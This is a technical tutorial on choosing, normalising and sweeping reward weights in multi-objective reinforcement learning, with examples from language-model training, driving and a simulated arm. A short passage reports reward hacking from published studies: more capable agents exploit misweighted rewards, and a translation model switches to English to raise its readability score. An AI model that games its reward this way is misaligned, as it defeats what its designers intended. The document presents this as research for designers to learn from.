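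The mean and standard deviation are the group's. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved that for large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between one reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For the two rewards above, the correlations are 0.995 and 0.10. Their method, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward before adding:

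A_j = sum over rewards i of (r_ij − mean of r_i) / standard deviation of r_i

With K uncorrelated rewards, every correlation becomes 1/√K, which is 0.71 for two.

They tested both methods on translation into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Readability scores varied more. These are the results for a small Llama model, with another language model judging overall quality against the original model's translations:

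| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The GRPO model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually answered in English. In translation into Chinese, 68.7% of the model's outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for the wrong language reduced these figures to 1.2% and 0.6%, so fixing the reward solved most of the problem without a new algorithm.

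In another experiment, a score for answer quality conflicted with a reward for suitable length. With MO-GRPO, both stayed close to their starting values. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when both objectives matter, but a designer who wanted better answers would have seen almost no improvement.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different fault in GRPO, which can give a partial success the same advantage as a complete one. Suppose an answer can earn one point for correctness and one for format, and each group has two answers. If the first answer earns nothing and the second earns one point, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the second earns both points.

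GDPO also normalises each reward within the group. It then multiplies each normalised reward by its weight, adds them up and normalises the sums across the whole training batch. Before that last step, the answer with both points has an advantage of 1.41 instead of 0.71.

When a small model had to call software tools, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting over five runs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. In mathematics, models were rewarded for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got 29.4% right after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO, and GDPO also produced fewer overlong answers. The original model had scored 29.8%, so GDPO shortened the answers without improving accuracy. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO was slightly more accurate on two of the five mathematics tests, but GDPO kept more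 answers within the limit on all five.

Normalisation did not make the weights easy to use. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. The share of overlong answers on AIME moved by at most 1.3 percentage points at weights of 0.75 and 0.5 under either method, and clearly rose only at 0.25. They attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn. The pattern also resembles the flat stretches between breakpoints, and four weight values are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

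The weights had a steadier effect once only correct answers could earn the length reward. At equal weights, this change raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, describe a related limit. They used GDPO to train a model that grades other models' answers, and its format reward levelled off after about 50 training steps. When nearly all attempts score the same on a reward, that reward provides no useful signal, whatever its weight. (Their remedy was to adapt the weights during training.)

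### What normalisation costs

Dividing each term by its standard deviation replaces the designer's exchange rate with one that depends on the data. If the written weights are w_s for safety and w_c for comfort, and the standard deviations are σ_s and σ_c, the exchange rate changes from w_s / w_c to

(w_s / σ_s) / (w_c / σ_c)

Suppose each penalty is divided by its standard deviation and both weights are 1. In heavy traffic, safety cost has a standard deviation of 0.5 and discomfort has one of 0.05, so one unit of discomfort offsets ten units of safety cost. On a rough, empty road the standard deviations are reversed, and one unit of safety cost offsets ten units of discomfort. Although the weights are the same, a unit of safety cost counts one hundredth as much relative to discomfort in heavy traffic, where safety matters most, as it does on the empty road.

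In group-normalised training, how much a violation counts relative to the other objectives can change from one prompt to the next, because it depends on how many answers in the group share the violation. If one answer out of 16 is too long, its normalised length score is −3.75, but if eight are too long, each scores −0.97.

Normalisation can also cancel a weight. Multiplying any reward by a positive constant does not change how MO-GRPO ranks answers, which Ichihara and colleagues count as an advantage. But the method also cancels a factor of ten that a designer has deliberately applied to the collision penalty. To have an effect, the weight has to come after the division, as it does in GDPO and in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which used GDPO to train a search agent. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that MO-GRPO's equal weighting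 can be a problem when priorities differ, as with safety and style.

*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets scale and priority separately. It divides each reward by its standard deviation, measured on about 5% of the training data, then multiplies the reward for covering the right topics by 2. Because these numbers stay fixed, the designer can calculate the exchange rate between rewards once and judge whether it is acceptable. Ichihara and colleagues also tried fixed scales, which prevented the translation failures about as well as MO-GRPO, but they warn that fixed scales can make learning unstable when new data have a different spread.

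### Stated weights and measured importance

Objectives with equal spreads can still have unequal influence if they are correlated. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli give the example of a dean who weights publications, teaching and administration equally. They measure each variable's importance by its squared correlation with the total score. If publications have a variance of 7 and the other two a variance of 1, publications are 49 times as important as either. If the dean standardises all three, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each of these is almost three times as important as publications.

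A reward function can count the same harm twice. For example, a penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both include damage to the car, so that damage has more influence on the total reward than either weight alone would give it.

Using a measure that also allows for curved relationships, Paruolo and colleagues found large discrepancies between weight and importance in published indices. The 2009 Human Development Index gave its four variables weights between 11% and 33%, but all four were about equally important. In the Sustainable Society Index, two components each had a weight of 2/7, but holding one constant would have removed about two thirds of the variation in countries' scores, and holding the other constant would have removed less than a tenth.

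They also calculated the weights that would produce the stated importance. For four of the five indices tested, some of these weights were negative, so positive weights alone could not have produced that importance.

An agent's returns change as it learns, whereas countries' scores stay the same while a statistician analyses them. A designer therefore has to repeat such measurements during training.

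### Checklist

1. Write the unit beside every weight, and note whether the penalty applies per event, per step or per second.
2. Add up each penalty over a short, a typical and a long episode, and compare the totals with the cost of one collision.
3. Repeat the calculation with the discount factor used in training, placing the collision at the end.
4. If the step duration changes, adjust the penalties per step and the discount factor.
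5. Compare the return for finishing the task with the return for every other way of ending the episode, both at the start and halfway through.
6. Measure the standard deviation of each weighted term and its correlation with the others, early and late in training.
7. Find out whether the training software normalises rewards and whether it applies the weights before or after doing so, then work out the resulting exchange rate.

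## Choosing starting values: equal weights or informed weights

Once the penalties are on a known scale, the designer needs weights for the first training run. The designer can give every objective the same weight, or use outside knowledge, such as prices or the judgement of the people affected, to work out how much of one objective is worth giving up for another. Many designers do neither, and all eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned a weighted sum by trial and error. The starting weights can affect the final weights in such tuning.

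### What equal weights assume

Equal weights treat one unit of each objective as worth the same, which makes sense if the units are comparable and the designer has no strong reason to favour one objective. In the car example, Fast and Smooth tie at weights of 1, but counting each jolt twice would make Smooth the winner.

Gupta, Bhambri and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning based approach for User-Centric Power Optimization*, trained a controller for household appliances with two rewards, one for the power saved and one for how closely the controller matched the residents' own settings. In one version, they set both weights to 1 because they considered the objectives equally important. They described each setting by the power it uses. If a mismatch is penalized in the same units, switching off a 100-watt lamp that somebody wants on gains 100 for power and loses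 100 for satisfaction. With equal weights, the controller would then receive the same total reward for following the residents' settings as for switching everything off.

### Why equal weights predict well

The best-known argument for equal weights comes from psychology. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares ways of predicting an outcome from several scores, such as predicting a student's grades from test results and personality ratings. One way is to fit the weights to past cases by regression. Dawes called weights from any other source "improper", including equal or even random weights.

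The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome in four of the comparisons. The random weights had the right signs but random sizes. The last column shows how fitted weights did on new cases.

| Outcome to predict | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
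| Student grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teaching staff | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges in every comparison, and fitted weights did better than equal weights only on the psychiatric diagnoses. According to Dawes, regression needs 15 to 20 cases per score before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights. The psychiatric data had 78 patients per score (861 patients and 11 scores), while the grade data had 9 students per score (90 students and 10 scores).

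An even cruder formula, the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments, predicted whether couples were happy. Harford (2026) recounts in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued.

Such formulas work because many different weights give nearly the same predictions. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal spreads, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, although their exchange rates between X and Y differ by a factor of four. Dawes says the scores need a common scale, since equal weights on incomparable variables would be "nonsensical", and should not be negatively correlated.

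### Why control is different

On a Pareto front, objectives tend to be negatively correlated, because a policy that gains on one must lose on another. If X and Y have a correlation of ρ, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y is

(4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ)

This falls to 0.5 at ρ = −0.5 and to zero at ρ = −0.8. Progress and safety have a correlation of about −0.95 across Fast, Smooth and Cautious, so after standardisation the two sums would have a correlation of −0.64 and would tend to rank the policies in opposite orders.

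Decision analysts raised this problem in the debate over equal weighting. Newman (1976) noted evidence that unequal weights might be unnecessary in practical decisions. Stillwell and Edwards then showed that the choice becomes sensitive to the weights if the decision-maker first discards every dominated option. Discarding these options also changes the conditions for a theorem that supports equal weights. An exact training algorithm with positive weights discards dominated policies automatically.

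A prediction formula also doesn't change the cases it scores. An admissions formula ranks the students who apply, but a training algorithm searches a huge number of policies for the one that scores highest. Giving one measure slightly too much weight would misplace a few applicants, whereas an agent can make the same bad trade-off thousands of times. Admissions staff can also check their formula against students' later grades. A reward function defines what counts as success, so designers can't tell from the total reward alone that the weights are wrong.

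One of Dawes's examples uses equal weights to make a choice rather than a prediction. In 1974, the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what mattered and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers suggested equal ones. The winning bullet had more stopping power than the standard one and was less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders, and all parties accepted it.

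This success is weaker evidence for equal weights than it appears. Any positive weights would have ranked the new bullet above the standard one, because it was better on all three measures. Dawes notes in a footnote that only eight bullets were on the Pareto front and that any weighting rule would have picked one of those. Among the eight, equal weights in effect counted harm twice and stopping power once, because the ratings for injury and for risk to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated.

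### Equal and targeted weights in language-model training

In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) tested equal weights during training. They trained two language models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion, to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Software scored each valid diagram from 0 to 1 on syntactic quality (whether it follows the rules of the notation), pragmatic quality (whether it is simple enough to read) and semantic quality (whether it matches a reference diagram). The training algorithm, which is related to GRPO, compared four diagrams at a time for the same description.

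Rombach and colleagues tested six rewards. Three targeted rewards each gave 60% of the weight to one quality and 20% to each of the other two. Two more had equal weights and the same formula but ran on separately written software. These five scored an invalid diagram −1. The sixth also had equal weights but scored an invalid diagram zero. Each reward was tried on both models, with and without earlier training on example diagrams, and with and without a grammar that restricted the output. This made 48 configurations, each tested on 105 descriptions.

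These are the results for models that had first learned from examples, without the grammar. Each cell lists the syntactic, pragmatic and semantic scores, averaged over valid diagrams, with the number of valid diagrams in brackets.

| Reward | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.824, 0.794, 0.561 (36) | 0.869, 0.807, 0.595 (78) |
| Equal weights | 0.926, 0.934, 0.594 (102) | 0.888, 0.923, 0.567 (101) |
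| 60% syntactic | 0.662, 0.884, 0.551 (82) | 0.881, 0.930, 0.585 (99) |
| 60% pragmatic | 0.871, 0.813, 0.593 (82) | 0.812, 0.946, 0.592 (102) |
| 60% semantic | 0.801, 0.822, 0.564 (38) | 0.816, 0.962, 0.548 (92) |

For Llama, every targeted reward lowered the quality it was supposed to raise. Giving syntax 60% of the weight reduced the syntactic score from 0.926 to 0.662, lower than before reinforcement learning.

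At an exact optimum, raising an objective's weight could not make that objective worse, as it did here. The scores show that training missed the optimum. Under the syntax-weighted formula, the valid diagrams of the equal-weight Llama earn 0.861 on average, while those of the Llama trained on that formula earn only 0.684. The Llama trained on that formula also produced more invalid diagrams. Under each of the other two targeted formulas, the equal-weight Llama again scores higher than the Llama trained on it. The experiment therefore shows how hard each reward was to train on, not which policy is best for each set of weights.

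Rombach and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that a model that has already learned from examples may produce diagrams with similar syntax, so a reward dominated by syntax gives a noisy signal when the algorithm compares them. The second is that all three qualities depend on the structure of the same diagram, and optimizing heavily for one may damage that structure. They tested neither, and the first seems incomplete because the other two scores would still distinguish the diagrams if syntax hardly varied.

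The weights affected Qwen's scores, though not always as intended. The pragmatic reward raised the pragmatic score from 0.923 to 0.946 but lowered the syntactic score from 0.888 to 0.812. The semantic reward lowered the semantic score and raised the pragmatic one. Rombach and colleagues think pragmatic quality is the easiest to improve, because a model can always draw a simpler diagram. With equal weights and no penalty for invalid diagrams, Qwen settled on what looked like a single simple template, and its syntactic score was almost the same for every description.

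The two equal-weight rewards with the same formula should be identical, so any difference between their scores probably comes from something other than the weights. On Llama, one gave a syntactic score of 0.926 and the other 0.869. Without the earlier training on examples, they gave 0.664 and 0.839, a difference of 0.175. The drop of 0.264 under the syntactic reward is larger, but with one reported result per configuration, it is hard to know how much of it the weights caused.

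Equal weights did not reliably prevent a collapse either. The 0.664 came from an equal-weight run, and the semantic reward beat that run on all three qualities from the same starting point. The claim that equal weighting "consistently outperforms" targeted weighting is therefore too strong.

The result was also affected by the choice to give equal weights to the three scores rather than to the individual measures. The syntactic score averages 16 measures, the pragmatic score 15 and the semantic score 7, so one semantic measure counts more than twice as much as one syntactic measure. Equal weights on all 38 measures would have given semantic quality 18% of the total instead of 33%.

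Rombach and colleagues recommend equal weights as the default unless there is strong evidence for other weights. This is sensible for similar tasks, where every score runs from 0 to 1 and no single failure is a disaster. But they studied only one task, two models and one degree of imbalance, and they acknowledge that milder imbalances might not cause failure. Their result does not carry over to driving a car, where a failure can injure people.

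### Swing weighting

Swing weighting is a way to turn judgements into weights. Instead of asking how important safety is, it asks how much an improvement from the worst plausible level of safety to the best would be worth, compared with similar improvements in the other objectives. For the car, the steps are:

1. Estimate the worst and best plausible return for each objective, for example from test drives with simple hand-written controllers.
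2. Imagine a policy that is worst on everything, choose the objective to improve first, and give that full improvement 100 points.
3. Give the other improvements points in proportion. If improving progress from worst to best is worth 40% as much, it gets 40.
4. Divide the points by the size of the range to get points per unit.
5. Divide everything by the goal's points per unit, so that the goal has a weight of 1.

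| Objective | Worst to best | Points | Points per unit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cost | 5 to 0 | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| Goal | 6 to 10 | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Discomfort | 3 to 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |

Step 4 is easy to forget, but a weighted sum needs it. *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* explains that the weights represent acceptable trade-offs only if they are proportional to the relative value of unit changes.

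The designer can now check the exchange rates. With these weights, avoiding one near-collision is worth two units of progress or four hard jolts. If four jolts seem too few, the designer should revise the points before training.

With w_s = 2 and w_c = 0.5, the totals are 1 for Fast, 2.5 for Smooth and 4.25 for Cautious. The points don't need to be precise, because Cautious remains the best policy until the safety points fall to about 54.

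### People neglect ranges

The points should change when the range changes. Suppose the designer realises that safety cost on busy roads can reach 50 instead of 5. Reducing it from 50 to 0 is worth ten times as much as reducing it from 5 to 0, so the larger reduction should get 1,000 points. If the designer leaves safety at 100 points, its weight falls by 90% to 0.2, even though the roads are more dangerous than first thought, and Fast becomes the best of the three policies.

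Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the attribute ranges and found that people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires under both methods tested. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports that the average adjustment in their study was 0.34 on an index from 0 (no adjustment) to 1 (full adjustment).

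The wording of the question strongly affects how much people account for ranges. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods in two experiments. By Monat's account, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when people stated trade-offs. Fischer argues that people pay more attention to ranges when the task makes them compare changes in one objective with changes in another. Swing weighting therefore reduces range neglect but doesn't eliminate it.

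Two experiments in Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suggest, more charitably, that people already have plausible ranges in mind and see no reason to change their weights after an artificial change in the options. If so, a designer who asks for importance ratings may get sensible answers based on ranges that nobody has written down.

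Monat illustrates the problem with a buyer who gives price 70% of the weight when choosing between three cars priced from $15,900 to $16,100. If the cheapest car scores 10 on price and the most expensive scores 0, the cheapest car wins, although it is the worst or tied for worst on everything else. When the weights are fully adjusted for the ranges, price gets only 18% and the most expensive car wins.

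Monat's remedy is to fix the ends of each scale from experience, not from the options at hand, and then use ordinary importance weights. Fixed ends suit reward design because the weights don't have to change when new policies appear. But the people who set the weights still need to know where the ends are, or the weights cannot represent trade-offs.

Range neglect is not the only hazard. Keeney describes 12 mistakes that people frequently make when they set value trade-offs.

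### Weights from prices

For some objectives, the designer can look up a price or ask people for one, which decision analysts call pricing out. Von Winterfeldt, Eppel and Borcherding included pricing out among four methods that 200 people used to weight concerns about nuclear waste sites. Knox and colleagues propose a monetary reward for driving that would score a trip by how much it changes the expected net profit of everybody affected. They know of monetary rewards for stock trading and tax collection, but not for driving.

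Suppose passengers would pay $20 to arrive an hour sooner. The US government values a statistical life at $11.6 million, so a one-in-a-million risk of death costs $11.60, the same as about 35 minutes of delay.

Converting penalties to money can also show what an existing reward implies. Knox and colleagues list the reward for LeTS-Drive, a system that learned to drive through crowds. It included a penalty of 0.1 for every tenth of a second and a penalty of 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for hitting a pedestrian or obstacle at v metres per second. At 10 metres per second, the collision penalty equals the time penalty for 100,500 seconds of driving, or about 28 hours. If an hour is worth $20, the penalty for hitting a pedestrian at that speed is equivalent to about $560.

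Some outcomes don't have a simple price per unit. Knox and colleagues compare a ride service that cancels half its trips with one that always drops passengers halfway. Both make the same progress on average, so a price per kilometre would treat them as equal, but the researchers would much rather use the service that cancels. Prices based on willingness to pay also depend on what people can afford, so they may give less weight to harm in poorer neighbourhoods unless the designer uses one value for everyone.

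A realistic collision penalty can be hard to train with, because a car that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a low collision weight and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The designer should write down the true value before training so that the low one isn't kept by accident.

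### Which start to use

For the car, equal weights could mean equal weights per unit or over the full ranges used for swing weighting. These two choices lead to different policies, and neither matches the swing weights.

| Starting point | w_s | w_c | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights per unit | 1 | 1 | Fast and Smooth tie |
| Equal weights on full ranges | 0.8 | 2 | Smooth |
| Swing weights | 2 | 0.5 | Cautious |

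When discomfort is divided by its full range of 2 and safety by its full range of 5, equal weights make one jolt count as much as two and a half near-collisions, even though nobody chose that rate.

Informed weights are a better starting point than equal weights when one objective includes serious or irreversible harm, when the objectives have real-world units, or when someone can defend a trade-off between the objectives. Rough judgements may be enough. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* simulated decisions with random errors in the weights, and at some error levels, judgements about the ratios of weights did better than judgements about their order alone. But the simulation assumed unbiased judgements, so this result may not hold when the person setting the weights is prone to range neglect.

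Equal weights are the better starting point when the scores are similar in kind and spread, no single failure is very serious, and nobody has a good reason for any other ratio. They can also break a deadlock over priorities, as in Denver, provided no harm is listed twice. If the designer can collect votes and fit weights to them, equal weights are the obvious baseline.

A designer who can train twice can start one run with equal weights and the other with informed weights. If both runs find the same policy, and it is the best one for each set of weights, it is also the best for any weights on the line between them.

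## Varying the weights and reading the results

Any set of starting weights is a guess about how training will respond. A designer can test that guess with a weight sweep, which is a set of training runs that differ only in one or more weights. The sweep shows which weights give acceptable behaviour and how far the designer can change them before the behaviour changes. That range varies widely between published sweeps. In one, halving a single weight cut the success rate by more than half, while in another, a 200-fold change in a weight made no difference to success.

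### Designing the sweep

Because weights are exchange rates, a designer should space the trial values by equal factors rather than equal amounts. In the earlier speed example, where the best speed is 1/(2w), doubling w halves the speed, whether w goes from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 1.1 to 2.2. Trying 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 times the starting weight covers a 100-fold range in five runs. A logarithmic scale never reaches zero, so the designer should add one run without the penalty to see what the penalty contributes. If the best result comes from the lowest or highest weight tried, the designer should extend the sweep in that direction.

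Changing one weight at a time takes little compute, but it misses the effects of changing several together. Suppose the car in the running example could also stay parked, with zero progress, zero safety cost and zero discomfort. With the safety and comfort weights both at 1.2, Smooth is still the best policy. The table shows the best policy and its total when one or both weights double.

| | w_c = 1.2 | w_c = 2.4 |
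|---|---|---|
| w_s = 1.2 | Smooth, 3.4 | Smooth, 2.2 |
| w_s = 2.4 | Cautious, 2.3 | Parked, 0 |

If a designer doubles each weight separately, the car still drives. Doubling both at once makes the penalties for every trip larger than the reward, so the car stays where it is.

A full grid tests every combination of values, which takes 49 runs for two weights and 343 for three if each weight has seven values. A smaller design tests every combination of a low and a high value for each weight, which takes eight runs for three weights. With random combinations, 49 runs test 49 different values of each weight, while a 49-run grid tests only seven. If the designer can do only one extra run, doubling all the penalties together is a good choice because it tests whether the system is close to the point where it no longer attempts the task.

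Training also depends on chance. Two runs with the same weights can produce different policies if they use different seeds, the numbers that start a program's random number generator. Each setting therefore needs runs with several seeds. The best setting from a large sweep needs to be rerun with new seeds, since the best of 49 single runs probably scored well partly by luck.

Training with several seeds per setting takes time and money. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained more than 500 policies for a simulated human arm, and a single run could take between 12 and 72 hours. They began with seven seeds per setting in one task, saw little variation, and cut the number to three or one, particularly where performance was poor. This was reasonable, but it means that some of their failures rest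 on a single run. For the therapy chatbot in *TherapyGym*, the developers estimate that the main training run cost about $700, most of it for a language model that judged the dialogues. At that price, testing four penalty weights with five seeds each would cost about $14,000.

Testing also adds error. If a policy succeeds in 65 of 100 test drives, its true success rate could easily be nine percentage points higher or lower. A designer needs far more drives to compare rare harms, about 2,300 per policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between crash rates of 1% and 2%. Giving every policy the same test situations, as Selder and colleagues did, removes some of the chance differences. More test drives cannot show what training with a different seed would have produced.

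### Recording and comparing the runs

Total reward can't be used to compare runs with different weights. When w_c doubles in the table above, Smooth's total falls from 3.4 to 2.2 although the car drives the same way. The designer should record the unweighted return for each objective in every run, along with measures outside the reward, such as success rate and episode length.

Agents can behave differently even when their success rates are perfect. In one task that Selder and colleagues studied, the arm had to press whichever of four coloured buttons matched a display. Some agents succeeded almost every time but pressed the red button with the back of the hand, often after several attempts. The researchers noticed this in videos, and the slower completion times were another sign.

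The designer can also use the separate returns to check whether a run failed to find the best policy for its weights, as several did in the experiment by Rombach and colleagues. To do this, the designer calculates every policy's weighted total under every set of weights in the sweep. If another run's policy scores higher under a run's weights than the run's own policy, the designer should keep the higher-scoring policy for those weights and not attribute the difference between the two runs to the weights. A small gap may be noise, so the comparison is worth repeating over several seeds.

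The same records show which intervals between neighbouring weights are worth halving. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 1 and 3 is about 1.7.

### Weights that proved fragile

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which good weights became scarce as the number of requirements grew. An agent had to reach a goal in a small video-game arena while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time. Further versions required it to stay off lava and to keep its energy above a minimum, each 99% of the time. Each requirement carried a fixed penalty for every step on which the agent broke it. Roy and colleagues tried seven weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent for three million steps at every combination.

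All seven agents trained with only the marker requirement met it, and those with weights from 0.1 to 2 also did well at reaching the goal. When the lava requirement was added, only two of 49 agents met both requirements and performed well. None of the 343 agents trained with all three requirements met them all and performed well.

Of the two successful agents, one had a marker weight of 0.1 and a lava weight of 2, and the other had a marker weight of 0.25 and a lava weight of 1. The combinations 0.1 with 1 and 0.25 with 2 both failed. A designer changing one weight at a time to get from one working pair to the other would have hit a failing pair, whichever weight they changed first. With only one agent per combination, though, luck may account for some of these results.

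The range may also have started too high. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Roy and colleagues list for this arena, a penalty of 0.1 on every step adds up to 1, the same as the reward for reaching the goal. Both successful agents had marker weights at or near the bottom of the range, so lower weights would have been worth trying. Roy and colleagues showed that suitable policies exist by using a method that adjusts the weights during training. Their agent met five requirements, including these three, and reached the goal, though it trained for ten million steps instead of three million.

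The therapy chatbot also seemed to have a narrow range of workable weights, because only a penalty weight of 0.1 gave both stable training and few safety violations. Training for therapeutic skill alone made the chatbot slightly less safe, raising its violation rate from the untrained model's 0.38 to 0.43. The chatbot trained this way mishandled a crisis in 70% of test dialogues, compared with 10% for the one trained with the penalty.

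The chatbot trained without the penalty was also less skilful, with an average score of 0.53 instead of 0.59. With a penalty weight of zero, the reward depends only on skill, so the best policy for that reward would score at least as high as the chatbot trained with the penalty. Either training did not find that policy or the difference is noise. The violation rates are uncertain too, because a language model judged the violations. When the developers compared its safety ratings with clinicians' ratings, it caught most violations, but more than half of its warnings were false alarms.

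GRPO compares each dialogue only with others in its group, so the negative totals that the developers saw at larger penalties cannot by themselves explain the instability. The larger penalties more likely caused it by dominating those comparisons.

The negative totals are puzzling because the published formula, which adds nine skill scores, would give the untrained model an average of about 1.1 at a penalty of 0.2. If the software averaged the nine scores instead, the total would be about −0.14, and a violation would count nine times as much relative to skill as the formula implies. A log of the separate terms would show whether the software adds or averages the scores.

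In Lee and Kong (2025), *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, a higher safety weight made a simulated car less successful. The car skids on a slippery road and has to regain control without hitting obstacles 30 to 70 metres ahead. The reward has a weight of 0.8 on distance from obstacles, 0.2 on progress and 0.2 on an auxiliary term. The auxiliary term favours gentle acceleration, slow steering, little sideways slip and staying near the original path. The car also gets 50 points for regaining control and loses 50 for crashing, spinning or leaving the road.

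With these weights, the car succeeded in 81.8% of 500 test drives. Lee and Kong then lowered and raised each weight by half and tested each new setting on 100 drives.

| Weight changed | Success after lowering it by half | Success after raising it by half |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from obstacles | 78% | 65% |
| Progress | 59% | 73% |
| Auxiliary term | 38% | 66% |

The 78% result is too close to the original to count as a change. Results of 66% and below are too low to be chance variation in the test drives, but Lee and Kong do not state how many seeds they used for each setting, so variation in training may have contributed. The original weights were also nearly impossible to beat, because in 87 of the 91 drives that failed with them, an obstacle completely blocked the direction of the skid.

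Lee and Kong suggest that too much weight on safety made the car overly cautious while recovering from the skid. The reward for keeping clear of obstacles may also have exceeded the 50 points for regaining control, since it can reach 1.2 points per step at the higher weight and an average human demonstration lasted 128 steps. The fall in success is consistent with the rule that raising a weight cannot worsen its own objective, because the rule applies to the distance term. Lee and Kong report only the success rate, so the car may have kept farther from obstacles and still lost control more often.

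The auxiliary weight mattered most. Its term limits slip and sudden steering, which is part of staying safe on a slippery road, although a designer might have classed it as a comfort term.

A sweep's results can also go out of date when the agent becomes more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), trained agents of varying capability on flawed rewards, some of which had the right terms but the wrong weights. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the intended one, and in some cases the behaviour changed abruptly once capability passed a threshold. A weak agent may do no harm under bad weights only because it has not found the policy that exploits them. Designers should therefore repeat at least part of a sweep after they enlarge the network, lengthen the training or change the algorithm.

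### Weights with a wide working range

Selder and colleagues reached a much more encouraging conclusion. Their reward for the simulated arm had a penalty for the finger's distance from the target, a bonus for completing the task and, in some versions, a penalty for muscle effort. In the button task without the effort penalty, every bonus weight they tried from 0.5 to 100 gave a 100% success rate. Varying the distance weight from 0.1 to 10 also made little difference.

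A bonus weight of 0.25 was below the range that worked, and agents usually moved a finger towards the button but failed to press it. Large bonuses slowed training, an effect the success rate doesn't measure. Training took 12 million steps to settle at a bonus weight of 8, 17 million at 50 and 24 million at 100.

In a tracking task, where the finger had to follow a moving target, the agent received the bonus at every step the finger was inside the target. Bonus weights between 0.125 and 1 worked well, but a weight of 8 made tracking worse. Selder and colleagues think the repeated bonus added up to too much. Penalties can add up in the same way when they are applied at every step instead of once per event.

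The effort penalty made the weights harder to set. Selder and colleagues tested four formulas for effort, with weights from 0.05 to 20, and success began to fall at weights of 2 or more, depending on the formula. At weights above 10, agents trained with three of the formulas either could not do the button task or could press only the nearest button. Success was much less sensitive to the weight with the fourth formula, which penalised only the size of the muscle commands.

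Selder and colleagues recommend starting with the distance penalty and the bonus, and adding an effort penalty only if the movements are unstable. They tested this advice on two new tasks. When typing on a keyboard, an agent with a bonus weight of 30 and no effort penalty got at most 10% of characters wrong. When steering a toy car by joystick, an agent with a bonus weight of 1 succeeded every time. Omitting the bonus hurt performance far more than an imprecise weight would have. Without it, the typing error rate was over 75% and the toy car reached its target in only 40% of episodes.

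### What makes weights fragile

The size of the range tried does not explain why these studies disagree. Lee and Kong found large effects when the highest value of each weight was only three times the lowest, while Selder and colleagues found none when the highest bonus was 200 times the lowest. A narrow range can still make weights look safer than they are. If Selder and colleagues had tried effort weights only between 0.5 and 1.5, they would have missed most of the failures.

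Conflict between the objectives explains more. In the button task, moving the finger towards the button also brings it closer to earning the bonus, so many different weightings of the two lead to the same behaviour. Reducing effort conflicts with both, since every movement takes effort. Similarly, in the arena, looking at the marker hardly interfered with reaching the goal, but avoiding lava often meant giving up the direct route.

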